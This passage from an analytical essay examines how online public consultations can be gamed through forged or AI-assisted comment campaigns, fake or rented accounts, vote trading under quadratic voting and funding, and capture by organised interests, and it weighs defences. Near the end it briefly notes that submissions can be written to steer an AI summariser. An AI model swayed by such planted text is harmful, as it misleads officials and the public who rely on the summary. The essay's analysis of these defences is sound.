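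That is the suspicion in Southern California. In June 2025, a board that regulates air quality for 17 million people voted 7–5 against rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The board normally receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote.

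The headline overstates the evidence. The article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using it there. The agency wrote to 172 of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. One of the emails thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written.

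Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 letters were false. CiviClick says it contacted over half a million people, and 4 per cent of them could plausibly have agreed to send a letter. The board had other reasons to vote no, including opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

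Much smaller numbers may be enough. San Francisco Bay Area regulators were considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid a software company that uses AI, and that at least 85 of the letters urging caution came from that company. The regulators' staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the same quarter as the campaign, though neither would say what the money was for. Ten people whose names appeared on letters told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had never sent one.

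Takemura also describes two county commissioners in North Carolina who replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes similar complaints in Ohio about comments submitted in the names of people who hadn't authorised them or didn't exist.

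In all these cases, the evidence of false names is stronger than the evidence that AI wrote the letters. This matters for the remedy because screening for AI-written text would miss a forgery that a person wrote and would flag an honest resident who used a chatbot to improve her English.

California's new law mostly avoids that mistake. The governor signed it on 30 September, and GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) gives the text. The law bans people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency, but lets real people use AI to take part. It also allows agencies to use the detection tools that AI companies must now provide. However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), describes these as tools for detecting generated audio, images and video, so they would be little help with a letter. Two civil liberties groups opposed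 the bill because they thought it would hinder participation without doing much about fraud. The ban also covers only forgeries made with AI, so it wouldn't have applied to a lead generator that used ordinary software to invent names in 2017.

### Checking that an account belongs to a person

The most familiar defence is civil identity, or matching each participant to an official record. Decide Madrid, the city's participation website, checks people against the register of residents before they can vote on proposals. This check makes a second account very hard to get and confirms that participants live in the city.

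An identity check also excludes anyone the records don't cover. The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. A check can turn people away even in a country where nearly everyone has proof. When UK voters had to show photo identification at the 2024 general election, the Electoral Commission found that about 16,000 people, or 0.08 per cent of those who went to a polling station, could not vote because of the rule. That count leaves out people who stayed away, and in the Commission's survey about 4 per cent of non-voters gave the identification rule as their reason. A consultation might lose a larger share, since people care less about it than about an election, and a tenant who wants to complain about council housing may not want the council to have her name.

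Biometric checks don't need a government record. World ID, which began as part of the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, photographs a person's irises with a device called an Orb. Software turns the image into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If none matches, the person gets a credential. More than three million people had enrolled by early 2024.

A very small error rate can still exclude many people, because the software compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Suppose the chance that two different people's codes match by accident is one in 100 million. With three million people enrolled, a newcomer has about a 3 per cent chance of matching someone and being turned away as a duplicate. Others may be left out because they have eye conditions that make a scan difficult, live far from an Orb or refuse to be scanned. People also can't change their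 eyes if their biometric data leaks.

Vouching relies on existing members to verify new ones. In Proof of Humanity, an applicant submits a video and a deposit, and at least one verified person vouches for them. Other members then have several days to challenge the application in an online court. Applicants need no special hardware or official papers, but vouching is hardest for people who don't know any members, such as newcomers to a town. Videos are also easier to fake now than when the system began.

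All these checks can reveal more about people than a platform needs to know. A personhood credential is meant to prove only that its holder is a real person who hasn't already joined. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). It could work like this for a consultation:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a distinct person and puts a secret number on their phone.
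2. When the person joins the consultation, the phone combines the secret with the consultation's name to produce a code.
3. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows the code came from a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. If the same person tries to join again, the phone produces the same code and the platform refuses it. In a different consultation the code is different, so nobody can connect the two.

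A tenant could then complain without giving her name, and the council would know that she had complained only once. Makridis's pseudonymous communities would need something similar. A 2024 European Union regulation requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. The wallets must support pseudonyms, but a consultation would still have to make sure that each person could use only one.

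A credential that hides its holder's name still excludes the same people as the identity check required to get it. It also can't show whether the person using it is the one who passed the check. By 2023, buyers in China were offering money for Worldcoin accounts, including accounts from people in Cambodia and Kenya, at one point for a reported price of about $30.

### The people behind Idena's accounts

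The best evidence on what happens after people pass an identity check comes from Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019 to give each person one vote and an equal reward. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman traced nearly three years of its history in *Compressed to 0*.

Every one to three weeks, all members of the Idena network had to log in at the same moment and solve six puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed the same pictures in two orders, and members had to pick the order that told a story. Bots couldn't solve the puzzles at the time, and because everyone had to solve them at once, few people could keep more than one account. The network also made buying an account risky. It locked a fifth of each member's earnings, and a seller who still had the account's private key, the secret code that controls it, could withdraw that money after the sale.

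It worked by these standards, since bots failed to create fake accounts and the trade in accounts that troubled other projects didn't take hold. But people soon noticed that many accounts were sending their rewards to the same address at the same time. Modified versions of the software also hid the private key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020 a Russian operator admitted to running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who took the tests for pay while the operator controlled their accounts.

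The business made sense because the rewards were large compared with local wages. The median reward was $14 per session, for less than half an hour's work. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where another operator had over 1,400 paid accounts. An operator could pay people more than they would earn elsewhere and still keep most of the reward. Idena tried to alert these people with watermarks on the puzzles, but this had little effect.

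In March 2021 the network made pools visible by letting members officially delegate their accounts to them. Each pool had only one vote, whatever its size, but pools became more profitable because operators no longer had the cost of running separate software for every account. Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts that belonged to no pool fell from 62 to 27 per cent of the network, and pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22 to 61 per cent.

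Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts delegated to them. In every pool, they found signs that someone other than the members held the private keys, such as dozens of accounts making the same transaction at once. One pool in Egypt had used children. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools belonged to 23 entities. In May 2022 these entities controlled about 40 per cent of accounts and 48 per cent of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19 per cent of accounts and 24 per cent of rewards.

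Some of those members may have understood the arrangement and been content with it. The transactions can't show what people knew, but Ohlhaver and colleagues infer that most didn't understand it, partly because nobody complained publicly about being cheated. Operators have confirmed paying people for only about 14 per cent of the network's accounts, but the researchers left out 84 smaller pools that look similar. Although Nikulin founded Idena and, like Berman, holds its tokens, this gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly its first design failed.

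The operators took over the rewards but not the votes. The larger pools had 61 per cent of the accounts but only about 2.4 per cent of the votes, because each pool had a single vote. Members outside the pools had about 89 per cent of the votes, which they used in 2022 to change how the network paid people. If Idena had given each account a vote, as most consultations would, 23 entities would have had around two-fifths of the votes.

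A council would struggle to copy this protection. Idena's pools declared themselves because it saved them money, and the payments between accounts were on a public ledger. Ohlhaver and colleagues expect operators to hide their connections once being caught carries a penalty. A platform would then have to work out which accounts were acting together, and might penalise neighbours who merely agree with each other.

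Consultations rarely pay people to take part, so nobody would build a business on the rewards. But an organisation that wants a particular outcome can pay for accounts. At $14 each, 11 accounts, enough to win a place on the ten-statement slate, would cost $154. In elections, the secret ballot guards against vote buying because the buyer can't check how the seller voted, but someone who rents an online account casts the vote themselves.

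### One person, many agents

An identity check also doesn't control what a verified person does with software. A resident who directs 50 AI agents through one account gets no extra votes but can submit many more statements, all of which come from a real person.

The California committee's analysis describes Objector, a UK service that scans a planning application for grounds to object, ranks them by likely impact, and writes letters, speeches and videos for the user. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a plan near their home. Its users are real neighbours with real objections, so a personhood check would admit all of them, and planning officers would still have to read what they sent.

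California's law lets people use AI agents only if the "volume and frequency" are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", but it doesn't give a number. A retired resident who writes to the council every week might look less ordinary than an agent that sends one letter a month for somebody who never reads them. A platform can set a more exact limit, such as two statements per verified person.

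Under such a limit, anyone who wants more space needs other people's accounts, and AI delegates make these easier to get. The operators of Idena's pools had to pay people to turn up every few weeks. A company that offers free delegates could have residents pass an identity check once and then let its software read, write and vote for them. Whether the company was serving these residents or using them would depend on whether they knew what their delegates were doing. Few Habermolt users revised what their agents had submitted, even though they could see and correct everything. A platform could ask each person to confirm a vote before counting it, but people might confirm votes they had no part in choosing, since the people in Idena's pools also logged in on time and did what the network asked.

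## Can a rule tell collusion from ordinary organising?

Even if a platform has confirmed that every account belongs to a different person who casts their own votes, two people can still get more votes than quadratic voting should give them. Ewa cares only about the kerb, Ben cares only about the benches, and each has 100 voice credits. If each spends all 100 on their own concern, each item gets ten votes. If both put 50 credits on each item, each item gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1 votes.

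### Trading votes

An even split is the best the pair can do. Suppose they spend 100 of their 200 credits on the kerb, with x coming from Ewa and the rest from Ben:

votes for the kerb = √x + √(100 − x)

One more credit adds about 1/(2√x) votes if Ewa spends it and 1/(2√(100 − x)) if Ben does. Whenever these amounts differ, the pair can gain by moving credits from one person to the other, so their total peaks where the amounts are equal, at x = 50. The total is then 2√50 votes, or √2 times the original ten. The same holds for the benches. Yu, Gao and colleagues prove this result for a programme in which selected voters reward software projects (*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, 2025).

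The gain grows with the group. If m people with m different concerns each have B credits and divide them equally among all m items, then:

votes per item = m × √(B/m) = √m × √B

By trading votes, four people can each double their votes, and 100 people can each get ten times as many. If those 100 people have 100 credits each, they spend one credit per vote. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) makes the general point that people who secretly trade votes can get them at a linear price. The gain follows the same formula as for one person with m fake accounts, but an identity check doesn't help against vote trading because everyone is real.

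The pair do have to trust each other, because each can do better by breaking the agreement:

| | Votes for the kerb | Votes for the benches |
|---|---|---|
| Each backs only their own item | 10 | 10 |
| Both split their credits | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Ben splits, Ewa backs only the kerb | 17.1 | 7.1 |

Yu and colleagues therefore suggest changing the voters often, so that nobody can count on having a favour returned. That could work for a panel of grant reviewers, but a town can't rotate its residents. In their simulations, with 133 voters and 374 projects, colluding pairs barely changed the results of quadratic voting, but this is little evidence of what a group of 50 could do.

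A platform can't identify the trade from the ballots. Someone who cares equally about the kerb and the benches would also put 50 credits on each, so Ewa and Ben look like two people who each care about both.

With quadratic funding, the same trade costs a sponsor money. If Ewa gives £100 to a kerb project and Ben gives £100 to a bench project, neither project gets a subsidy. If each gives £50 to both, each project gets (√50 + √50)², or £200, and the sponsor pays half of it. For m people who each divide c pounds among m projects:

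funding per project = (m × √(c/m))² = m × c

So funding rises by a factor of m, whereas votes rose by a factor of √m. Ten people with £100 each could get £1,000 for each project. If the money went towards something only they wanted, the sponsor would be paying for a public benefit that didn't exist.

### Limiting what a pair can gain

Vitalik Buterin, one of the inventors of quadratic funding, proposed a defence in an online post, *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. It starts from the fact that the subsidy is a sum over pairs of contributors. If two people give a and b pounds, the project gets:

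(√a + √b)² = a + b + 2√(ab)

The first two terms are their own money, and the last is the subsidy that the pair creates. With more contributors, every pair adds a term like it. Buterin's method reduces each pair's term in three steps:

1. For each project, the platform multiplies the pair's two contributions and takes the square root. It adds the results across all projects to get T, a measure of how much the two people's giving overlaps.
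2. It calculates a discount factor, M/(M + T), where M is a number that the operator chooses.
3. It multiplies every subsidy that the pair creates by this factor.

Suppose M is £10. Ewa and Ben each gave £50 to both projects, so T is 50 + 50 = 100 and the factor is 10/110, or one eleventh. Their combined subsidy falls from £200 to about £18.

A pair always receives less than 2M, or £20, however much they give. Without the discount there is no limit, so two people could each put £1,000 into a fake project that pays them back, and collect £2,000 from the sponsor. For a group of k people, the limit is k(k − 1)M, because each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs can create up to 2M. With M at £10, ten people could extract at most £900, but 100 could extract up to £99,000. The method therefore works much better against a few friends than against a large organisation or a farm of fake accounts.

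This defence needs only a record of who gave what, not information about anyone's private life. But it wrongly penalises people who care strongly about the same thing. If the five residents who need the kerb fixed each give £100 to that and nothing else, every pair keeps only one eleventh of its subsidy, whereas two residents who each split £100 equally among ten projects, with only one project in common, keep half of theirs.

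A commenter on Buterin's post raised the case of people who care about climate change and back every environmental project. Buterin conceded that the method "discriminates against genuinely strong preferences" more than ordinary quadratic funding does, though the discount resets each funding round. He suggested a lower M for accounts with weaker proof of identity, which would also reduce the influence of people without good documents.

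The method also misses some collusion. Another commenter pointed out that two conspirators could each persuade strangers to support a different fake project. Because the conspirators never back the same project, their overlap is zero. Buterin agreed and doubted that any funding rule could distinguish a project that benefits people from one they have been tricked into thinking benefits them.

### Discounting shared affiliations

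Two people can belong to the same close-knit group without having backed many of the same projects. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) proposes using information about people's social groups to give a project more money if its supporters are diverse. It argues that quadratic funding goes wrong even when nobody cheats, because the proof that it is efficient assumes isolated, self-interested people. Friends who naturally support each other's causes affect the formula in the same way as conspirators.

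A later version, which Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) describe in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, works like this:

1. The platform records which groups each contributor belongs to. If someone belongs to several, it divides their weight among them.
2. For each pair of groups, it adds up the contributions from people who belong to the first but not the second, and from people who belong to the second but not the first.
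3. It multiplies the two sums and takes the square root.
4. It adds up the results over all pairs of groups, counting each pair in both orders.

Suppose four people give £25 each to a project. Ordinary quadratic funding would add a subsidy of £300, whoever they are. If two belong only to a disability group and two only to a traders' association, the new formula adds 2 × √(50 × 50), or £100. If all four belong only to the disability group, it adds nothing. (In practice, the platform then scales all the subsidies to fit its budget.)

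A council would need to know who belongs to which union, congregation or club, and many residents would reasonably refuse to say. It could use neighbourhoods or tax brackets instead, as Miller and colleagues suggest, but neighbours don't necessarily coordinate. The method would also discount a tenants' association that keeps a membership list, but not a circle of business owners who meet for dinner and keep no records.

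### What happened at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, has tried this in funding rounds that usually distribute between $50,000 and $200,000 in subsidies. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds, and six complained that ordinary quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects. Donors had no time to read every description, so they backed projects they recognised, and a team could gain more from marketing than from better work. One of the six added that projects which attracted attention but didn't deliver eventually lost support.

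Gitcoin had difficulty finding out which donors belonged to which group. It first looked at public blockchain records of event attendance and membership, but only about 20 per cent of donors had any such records. It then tried grouping donors who had backed exactly the same set of projects, but dropped this test because colluders could have avoided it by each making a few small donations elsewhere. It finally treated each project's donors as a group.

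The formula also needed revising. Its first version had stronger mathematical guarantees against collusion, but Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that the formula shrank nearly every contribution. Projects ended up with very similar amounts of funding, and people involved in the rounds worried that good projects weren't getting priority.

Of the 38 rounds held after the revised formula arrived in late 2023, 32 used it, either alone or blended with the old one. Those 32 rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. All eight managers thought the revised formula distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since an extra donation no longer guaranteed a larger subsidy. One said that donors who had independently reached the same view of which projects were good "start getting penalized".

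This is decent evidence that a community can use such a discount and that managers will choose it. It is much weaker evidence that the money went to better projects, because nobody measured what the projects achieved under each formula. The researchers' simulations favoured the new formula, but each simulation had only 25 imaginary people, one project and no limit on the subsidy. One of the researchers worked part-time for Gitcoin during part of the research, and Weyl co-invented the formula that the new one replaced.

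### When software infers the groups

Bridging rules don't need membership lists because they use people's votes to identify who usually disagrees with whom. X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, so researchers can test how well its bridging rule resists coordinated rating.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. When about 20 per cent of raters marked down every helpful note with a particular slant, none of those notes appeared, and the other notes were unaffected. Suppressing 90 per cent of the targeted notes took between 5 and 19 per cent of raters, depending on how polarised the raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from one side.

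Other tests looked at whether coordinated raters could get notes published. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used real data from X and found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7 per cent of lower-quality notes over the threshold for publication. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) ran a simulation using 10,000 unpublished notes and found that up to five accounts could get at most 4 per cent of them published, while up to 20 accounts could get about two-thirds published.

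Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, tested only the core of its algorithm. X has other safeguards and has added more in response to their findings, so these figures don't show how easily someone could manipulate Community Notes today. A new consultation that borrowed the core method without those safeguards would be easier to manipulate, especially if most statements had only a few dozen votes.

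The "coordinated" raters in the simulations by Truong and colleagues share a target but never communicate. Partisans who each disliked the other side's notes and marked them down independently would produce the same ratings. The algorithm removes raters who often disagree with its final verdicts, but if there are enough of them, they change the verdicts. In simulations where hostile raters marked down helpful notes of every kind, this filter stopped working when they made up about 12 per cent of all raters.

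### Ballots that nobody can sell

A secret ballot doesn't require the platform to guess who is colluding, because it makes agreements harder to enforce. It has to hide votes even from a buyer whom the voter wants to convince. An online version could work like this:

1. The platform checks that the voter is a distinct person, and her phone encrypts her ballot.
2. Until voting closes, she can replace the ballot without anyone else finding out.
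3. Only the last ballot counts, so showing a buyer an earlier one proves nothing.
4. The operator publishes the totals, with a mathematical proof that it counted the ballots correctly.

Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, explain that mass bribery is generally unrealistic in elections with secret ballots because it is hard to organise, expensive and punishable as a crime, and because it is difficult to check that people voted as promised. But many online organisations run by token holders publish every vote, so software can check a vote and pay for it automatically, and markets for votes already exist. Secrecy would also help members of these organisations who say they vote with influential people to protect their reputations.

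Secrecy would also disrupt the trade between Ewa and Ben, since neither could check that the other had split their credits. But people who trust each other don't need to check, so a secret ballot does more to stop vote trading among strangers than within a family or a close congregation. It also doesn't stop buyers who control the account itself, as the operators of Idena's pools did.

This defence needs little data, but the platform must be able to hide individual ballots from everyone, including its own staff. That conflicts with the other defences, which require data on who supported what. Software could calculate the discounts on encrypted votes, but a resident who lost influence would then struggle to find out why. Hiding ballots is also unfair to people who have a good reason to show how they voted, such as a representative whose members want to hold them to account.

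Published totals can also reveal how people voted. *B-Privacy* (2025) finds that, in organisations where some people have far more votes than others, these people become easier to identify when one option gets very little support. Small groups in a consultation would have a similar problem. If the council announced that five people had given the kerb 50 votes, everyone would know that each of the five had spent all 100 credits on it.

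### When bribes buy more under quadratic voting

Quadratic voting can make bribery cheaper than under one vote per token. Fábrega and colleagues prove this for organisations whose members hold different numbers of tokens. Counting the square root of each member's tokens reduces the power of large holders and increases everyone else's share of the vote. If small holders don't raise their price to match, the same bribe buys more influence.

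Suppose one member has 10,000 tokens and 100 others have 100 each. Someone bribes 60 of the small holders at £5 apiece, for a total of £300:

| | One vote per token | Votes = √tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The large holder | 10,000 votes | 100 votes |
| All 100 small holders | 10,000 votes | 1,000 votes |
| The 60 who take the bribe | 6,000 votes (30%) | 600 votes (55%) |

The £300 is enough to buy a majority only under the square-root rule. Fábrega and colleagues expect the price of a vote to rise where members care about the outcome and realise that their votes now matter more. It probably won't rise where members take little interest, as would be the case for most people who ignore consultations.

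The proof matters for designs such as vote-priced attention, where people can hold different stakes. It doesn't apply if every resident has the same 100 credits, because taking the square root then leaves everyone's share unchanged. But equal credits create a different opening for collusion, because the first vote on any item takes fewer credits than later ones. A resident who spends one credit on somebody else's cause gives it one vote, a tenth of what she could give by spending all 100. Her other 99 credits still give the kerb 9.95 votes instead of ten.

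Under quadratic voting, a campaign that persuades 1,000 people to spend one credit each gets as many votes as 100 people who each spend all 100 of their credits on one item. At one credit per vote, the campaign would match only ten such people. This is how quadratic voting should work if the 1,000 people mildly support the cause, but the totals would be the same if each had voted in exchange for a free coffee.

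### Solidarity or redundancy?

Forty residents might each spend 25 credits on a statement asking the council to keep a night bus. They could be hospital cleaners whose union debated the matter and agreed a position, members of a congregation whose minister raised it after a service, or strangers whom the bus company paid £10 each. The platform's records could be identical in all three cases. They don't show whether people believed in what they supported, whether anyone paid them, or whether they could have refused without getting into trouble.

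Buterin argues that discounting such groups is a benefit in itself, apart from improving security. Close-knit groups can already act together through means such as social pressure or, for local and national groups, taxes, so they need less subsidy than people who have never cooperated before. The pairwise method still subsidises them, but less than it would if they were strangers. Weyl's RadicalxChange essay *Why I Am a Pluralist* likewise treats cooperation across diversity as a core principle for designing institutions. On this view, a discount protects pluralism by keeping one large, well-organised group from taking money or attention away from all the smaller ones.

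Another argument is that if 40 people have heard the same speech, the fortieth can probably tell the council little that it didn't learn from the first. One commenter on Buterin's post argued that when the question is what to do about climate change, a million people demanding that something be done are no more help than one. The commenter thought this depends on whether voters are there as "pain sensors" or as "decision makers".

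A union could reply that the council should want to know how many people a problem affects. If 40 cleaners can't get home at night, the council should count all 40, even if they describe the problem in the same words. They vote alike because their shifts end at the same time, just as wheelchair users vote alike because they face the same kerbs. A discount on similar votes would count each of them for less because they share a problem.

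Discounting coordinated support also weakens organising, which people with little individual power have long relied on. A landlord with 40 flats can act alone, so the discount does not affect the landlord. The 40 tenants may have to organise before anyone takes notice of them. If the platform then discounts their support, they have an incentive to hide their association or leave it.

This dispute is partly about whether it is legitimate to support something for another person's sake. Miller and colleagues prove that quadratic funding spends too much when people care about one another. In their example, one project would benefit two people and another would benefit only one, but that one person has many friends who donate on their behalf. As the number of friends grows, the second project takes almost the entire budget. The researchers call this inefficient because they count only each person's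 direct benefit, a common practice in economics that avoids counting the same benefit twice. But residents who can walk may support fixing the kerb because Ewa can't get into the shops. Many people would call that good citizenship, and a rule that discounts it does penalise solidarity.

The objection is especially serious for a deliberation platform, where people are supposed to influence each other. If Ewa's statement persuades 40 neighbours, their votes will become more like hers. A rule that can't distinguish persuasion from collusion will discount the new supporters most heavily when deliberation has worked.

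Pluralism doesn't necessarily favour a discount either. Plurality notes that federal systems and power-sharing systems for divided societies give regions, religions, ethnic groups or professions a status beyond their numbers. These arrangements give organised groups extra weight for the sake of diversity.

A discount is much easier to justify when a platform is filling places on a slate than when it is counting support. Councillors need to read the night-bus statement only once, whether it has 40 supporters or 400, so the union has no good claim to a second place for the same point. But the number of people who need the bus should affect what the council decides. A platform could apply the discount when it fills the places, then show the full number of supporters beside each statement. The union would lose some repeat places, but all 40 of its members would still be counted. This wouldn't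 protect the five residents who need the kerb fixed, because a discount could take away their only place.

It wouldn't expose the bus company either. The council would need evidence from outside the voting data to do that. It could require campaigns to declare any payments to supporters, and ask a random sample of supporters whether anyone had paid or pressured them. Most of the cleaners could presumably explain why they needed the bus. The sample would have to be large, though, because few people may reply, as Southern California's air-quality regulator found when it checked its letters.

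## Who can capture the selection, and what limits them?

A company that pays people to back its statement may get caught when somebody checks. An organised interest can gain more lasting influence at less risk, without fake accounts or bribes, by attending every meeting, learning the procedure and sending officials the kind of comment they have to answer. The operator can capture the process with even less effort because it already runs it.

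### Who turns up

Some towns record who speaks at public meetings about new housing, so it is unusually clear who takes part. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, collected the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017, and matched thousands of speakers to voter records. Older people, men, homeowners, long-standing residents and people who vote in local elections were all more likely to speak. Almost two-thirds of speakers opposed new housing, a much larger share than in the general public. A sizeable minority of speakers, especially opponents, spoke at several meetings.

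Einstein and colleagues think this follows from who gains and who loses. A new block of flats may greatly change life for the people next door, while it lowers housing costs for everyone else too little for them to notice. Many of the people who would move in still live in another town and may not know about the meeting.

If a town were evenly divided over new housing and opponents were twice as likely to speak, two-thirds of the speakers would be opponents. A proportional selection rule would then give them two-thirds of the slate. Such a rule can represent participants fairly, but it doesn't account for residents who stayed away. An operator could give more weight to underrepresented groups, such as young renters, but this works only if the young renters who take part have similar views to those who don't.

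Making it easier to take part may not change the mix of people who do. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, used differences in when local governments offered remote access during the pandemic to study this. Ending remote access reduced the number of speakers but didn't clearly change the mix. A consultation website might likewise attract more of the same kinds of people.

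Residents may object to the imbalance less than one might expect. De Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer surveyed 13,619 people in 57 cities and found that the public prefers to hear from homeowners and long-standing residents. Telling people about the inequality made them only slightly more willing to hear from a renter.

### Whose comments change the rules

US federal agencies must publish most proposed regulations, invite comments and consider them before deciding, so researchers can compare what commenters asked for with what the agency did. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) summarises the best-known result, Yackee and Yackee's finding that only business comments influenced the content of final rules.

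Businesses may also have an advantage after the comments close, when interest groups can lobby the White House's Office of Management and Budget as it reviews important rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Even a perfectly fair slate would not limit lobbying at this stage.

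Large numbers of supporters don't make up for this. Balla, Beck and colleagues, in *Lost in the Flood?*, examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation writes a comment and its supporters send copies. The campaigns concerned 22 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Balla and colleagues compared them with a sample of comments that companies and other organisations wrote for themselves:

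| | Organisations' own comments | Mass campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Share the agency mentioned in its published response | 79% | 81% |
| Average number of mentions | 14 | 3 |
| Average share of requests consistent with the final rule | 42% | 26% |

The agency acknowledged campaigns about as often as organisations' own comments, but it engaged much less with what the campaigns said. That may be reasonable, since the average campaign letter was 227 words long and mostly stated a preference. After accounting for length and other differences, Balla and colleagues still estimated 11 mentions for a typical organisation's comment and three for a similar campaign.

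The last row is harder to interpret. Companies and industries subject to the rules wrote 81 per cent of the organisations' comments, while groups that wanted strict rules ran 68 per cent of the campaigns. The agency may have favoured one side, or one style of comment, or neither. The researchers also compared each campaign's broad demand for a stricter or looser rule with three features of the final text, which makes a full match less likely. The difference was not statistically significant in one of their three models.

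Officials can still use the number of letters when it suits them. In 2015 the head of the EPA told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on a water rule and that 87.1 per cent of them supported it. About 90 per cent of those comments came from campaigns.

Newer work makes it less clear that businesses get the rules they want. Fan and Yao divided 36 proposed EPA rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and used a language model to match them with comments from a sample of 70,075. The agency revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the others. But within the same proposed rule the difference could have been due to chance, and most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on.

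Organisations also seem to have won many small changes. They were the majority of commenters on 87 per cent of the heavily discussed obligations that the agency only reworded, but on just 57 per cent of those it changed in substance. This finding is fragile, because Fan and Yao had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. They conclude that the main inequality comes earlier, in who has the resources to find the obligation that affects them, understand it and contest it.

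Consistent with this, *DOCKET* also found that when a provision of a rule received any comments, the median number was only two. An organisation that can afford a lawyer to go through every clause will therefore often be one of two commenters on a provision, or the only one. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls a related problem "information capture", in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material that officials have to deal with.

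If businesses captured regulators this way, their comments should contain more evidence than others' do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Businesses may still have influence through private meetings or the research they fund, which the comments wouldn't show.

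Tran and colleagues first removed 10,452 comments with little text, 8,327 of them written by individuals. That makes sense in a study of citations, but in a consultation it would remove most of the public, including anyone who wrote one sentence about a kerb. The study therefore doesn't show that a platform could resist capture by ranking comments by the evidence they cite.

### What the operator can do

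The operator chooses the question, the opening statements, the language model and the model's instructions. Small choices about the model and its instructions can matter. Fan and Yao cite research showing that researchers who use AI to label text can reach wrong conclusions because of the model and prompt they choose.

An operator with a preferred answer could exploit this without altering any responses. Suppose one in ten AI summaries of a consultation leaves out an awkward complaint. Someone who tries 20 combinations of model and instructions then has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one summary without it, and can publish that one along with the exact prompt. Staff might also do this innocently, by adjusting the instructions until the summary looks right to people who share the minister's view.

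Participants can try to influence the model too, because anyone can write a submission designed to steer an AI summariser.

### A rule that anyone can recompute

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, propose taking most of this discretion away. They are concerned with binding votes in which each voter first sees a slate of arguments for and against. In their view, the choice of arguments is part of the democratic procedure, so the public should be able to check it as it checks the count. They set seven conditions:

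| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same data and settings always give the same slate | Run the software twice |
| Evidence locality | A statement's score depends only on that statement and a short, published list of related data | Change something else and see whether the score moves |
| Author blindness | It makes no difference who wrote a statement | Swap the authors' names |
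| Semantic abstinence | The software doesn't read the text when it picks the slate | Replace every text with a code |
| Reproducibility | Auditors can rebuild any past slate from the archive | Rebuild one |
| Contestability | Every score breaks down into parts that people can trace to public records | Add up the parts |
| Configurability | Each participant controls the settings of their own ranking | Give two people different settings and check both slates |

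A system that learns its ranking from people's behaviour fails at least four of these conditions, however well it ranks. Syed and colleagues treat the conditions as requirements that better performance cannot offset. They compare these requirements to the secret ballot, which societies keep even though it makes votes harder to audit.

Their own rule needs only arithmetic. When people vote, they can endorse a statement as their reason. Authors can also mark a statement as reinforcing one on the same side or rebutting one on the other. Its score is then:

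score = its own endorsements + a × (endorsements of statements it reinforces) + b × (endorsements of statements it rebuts)

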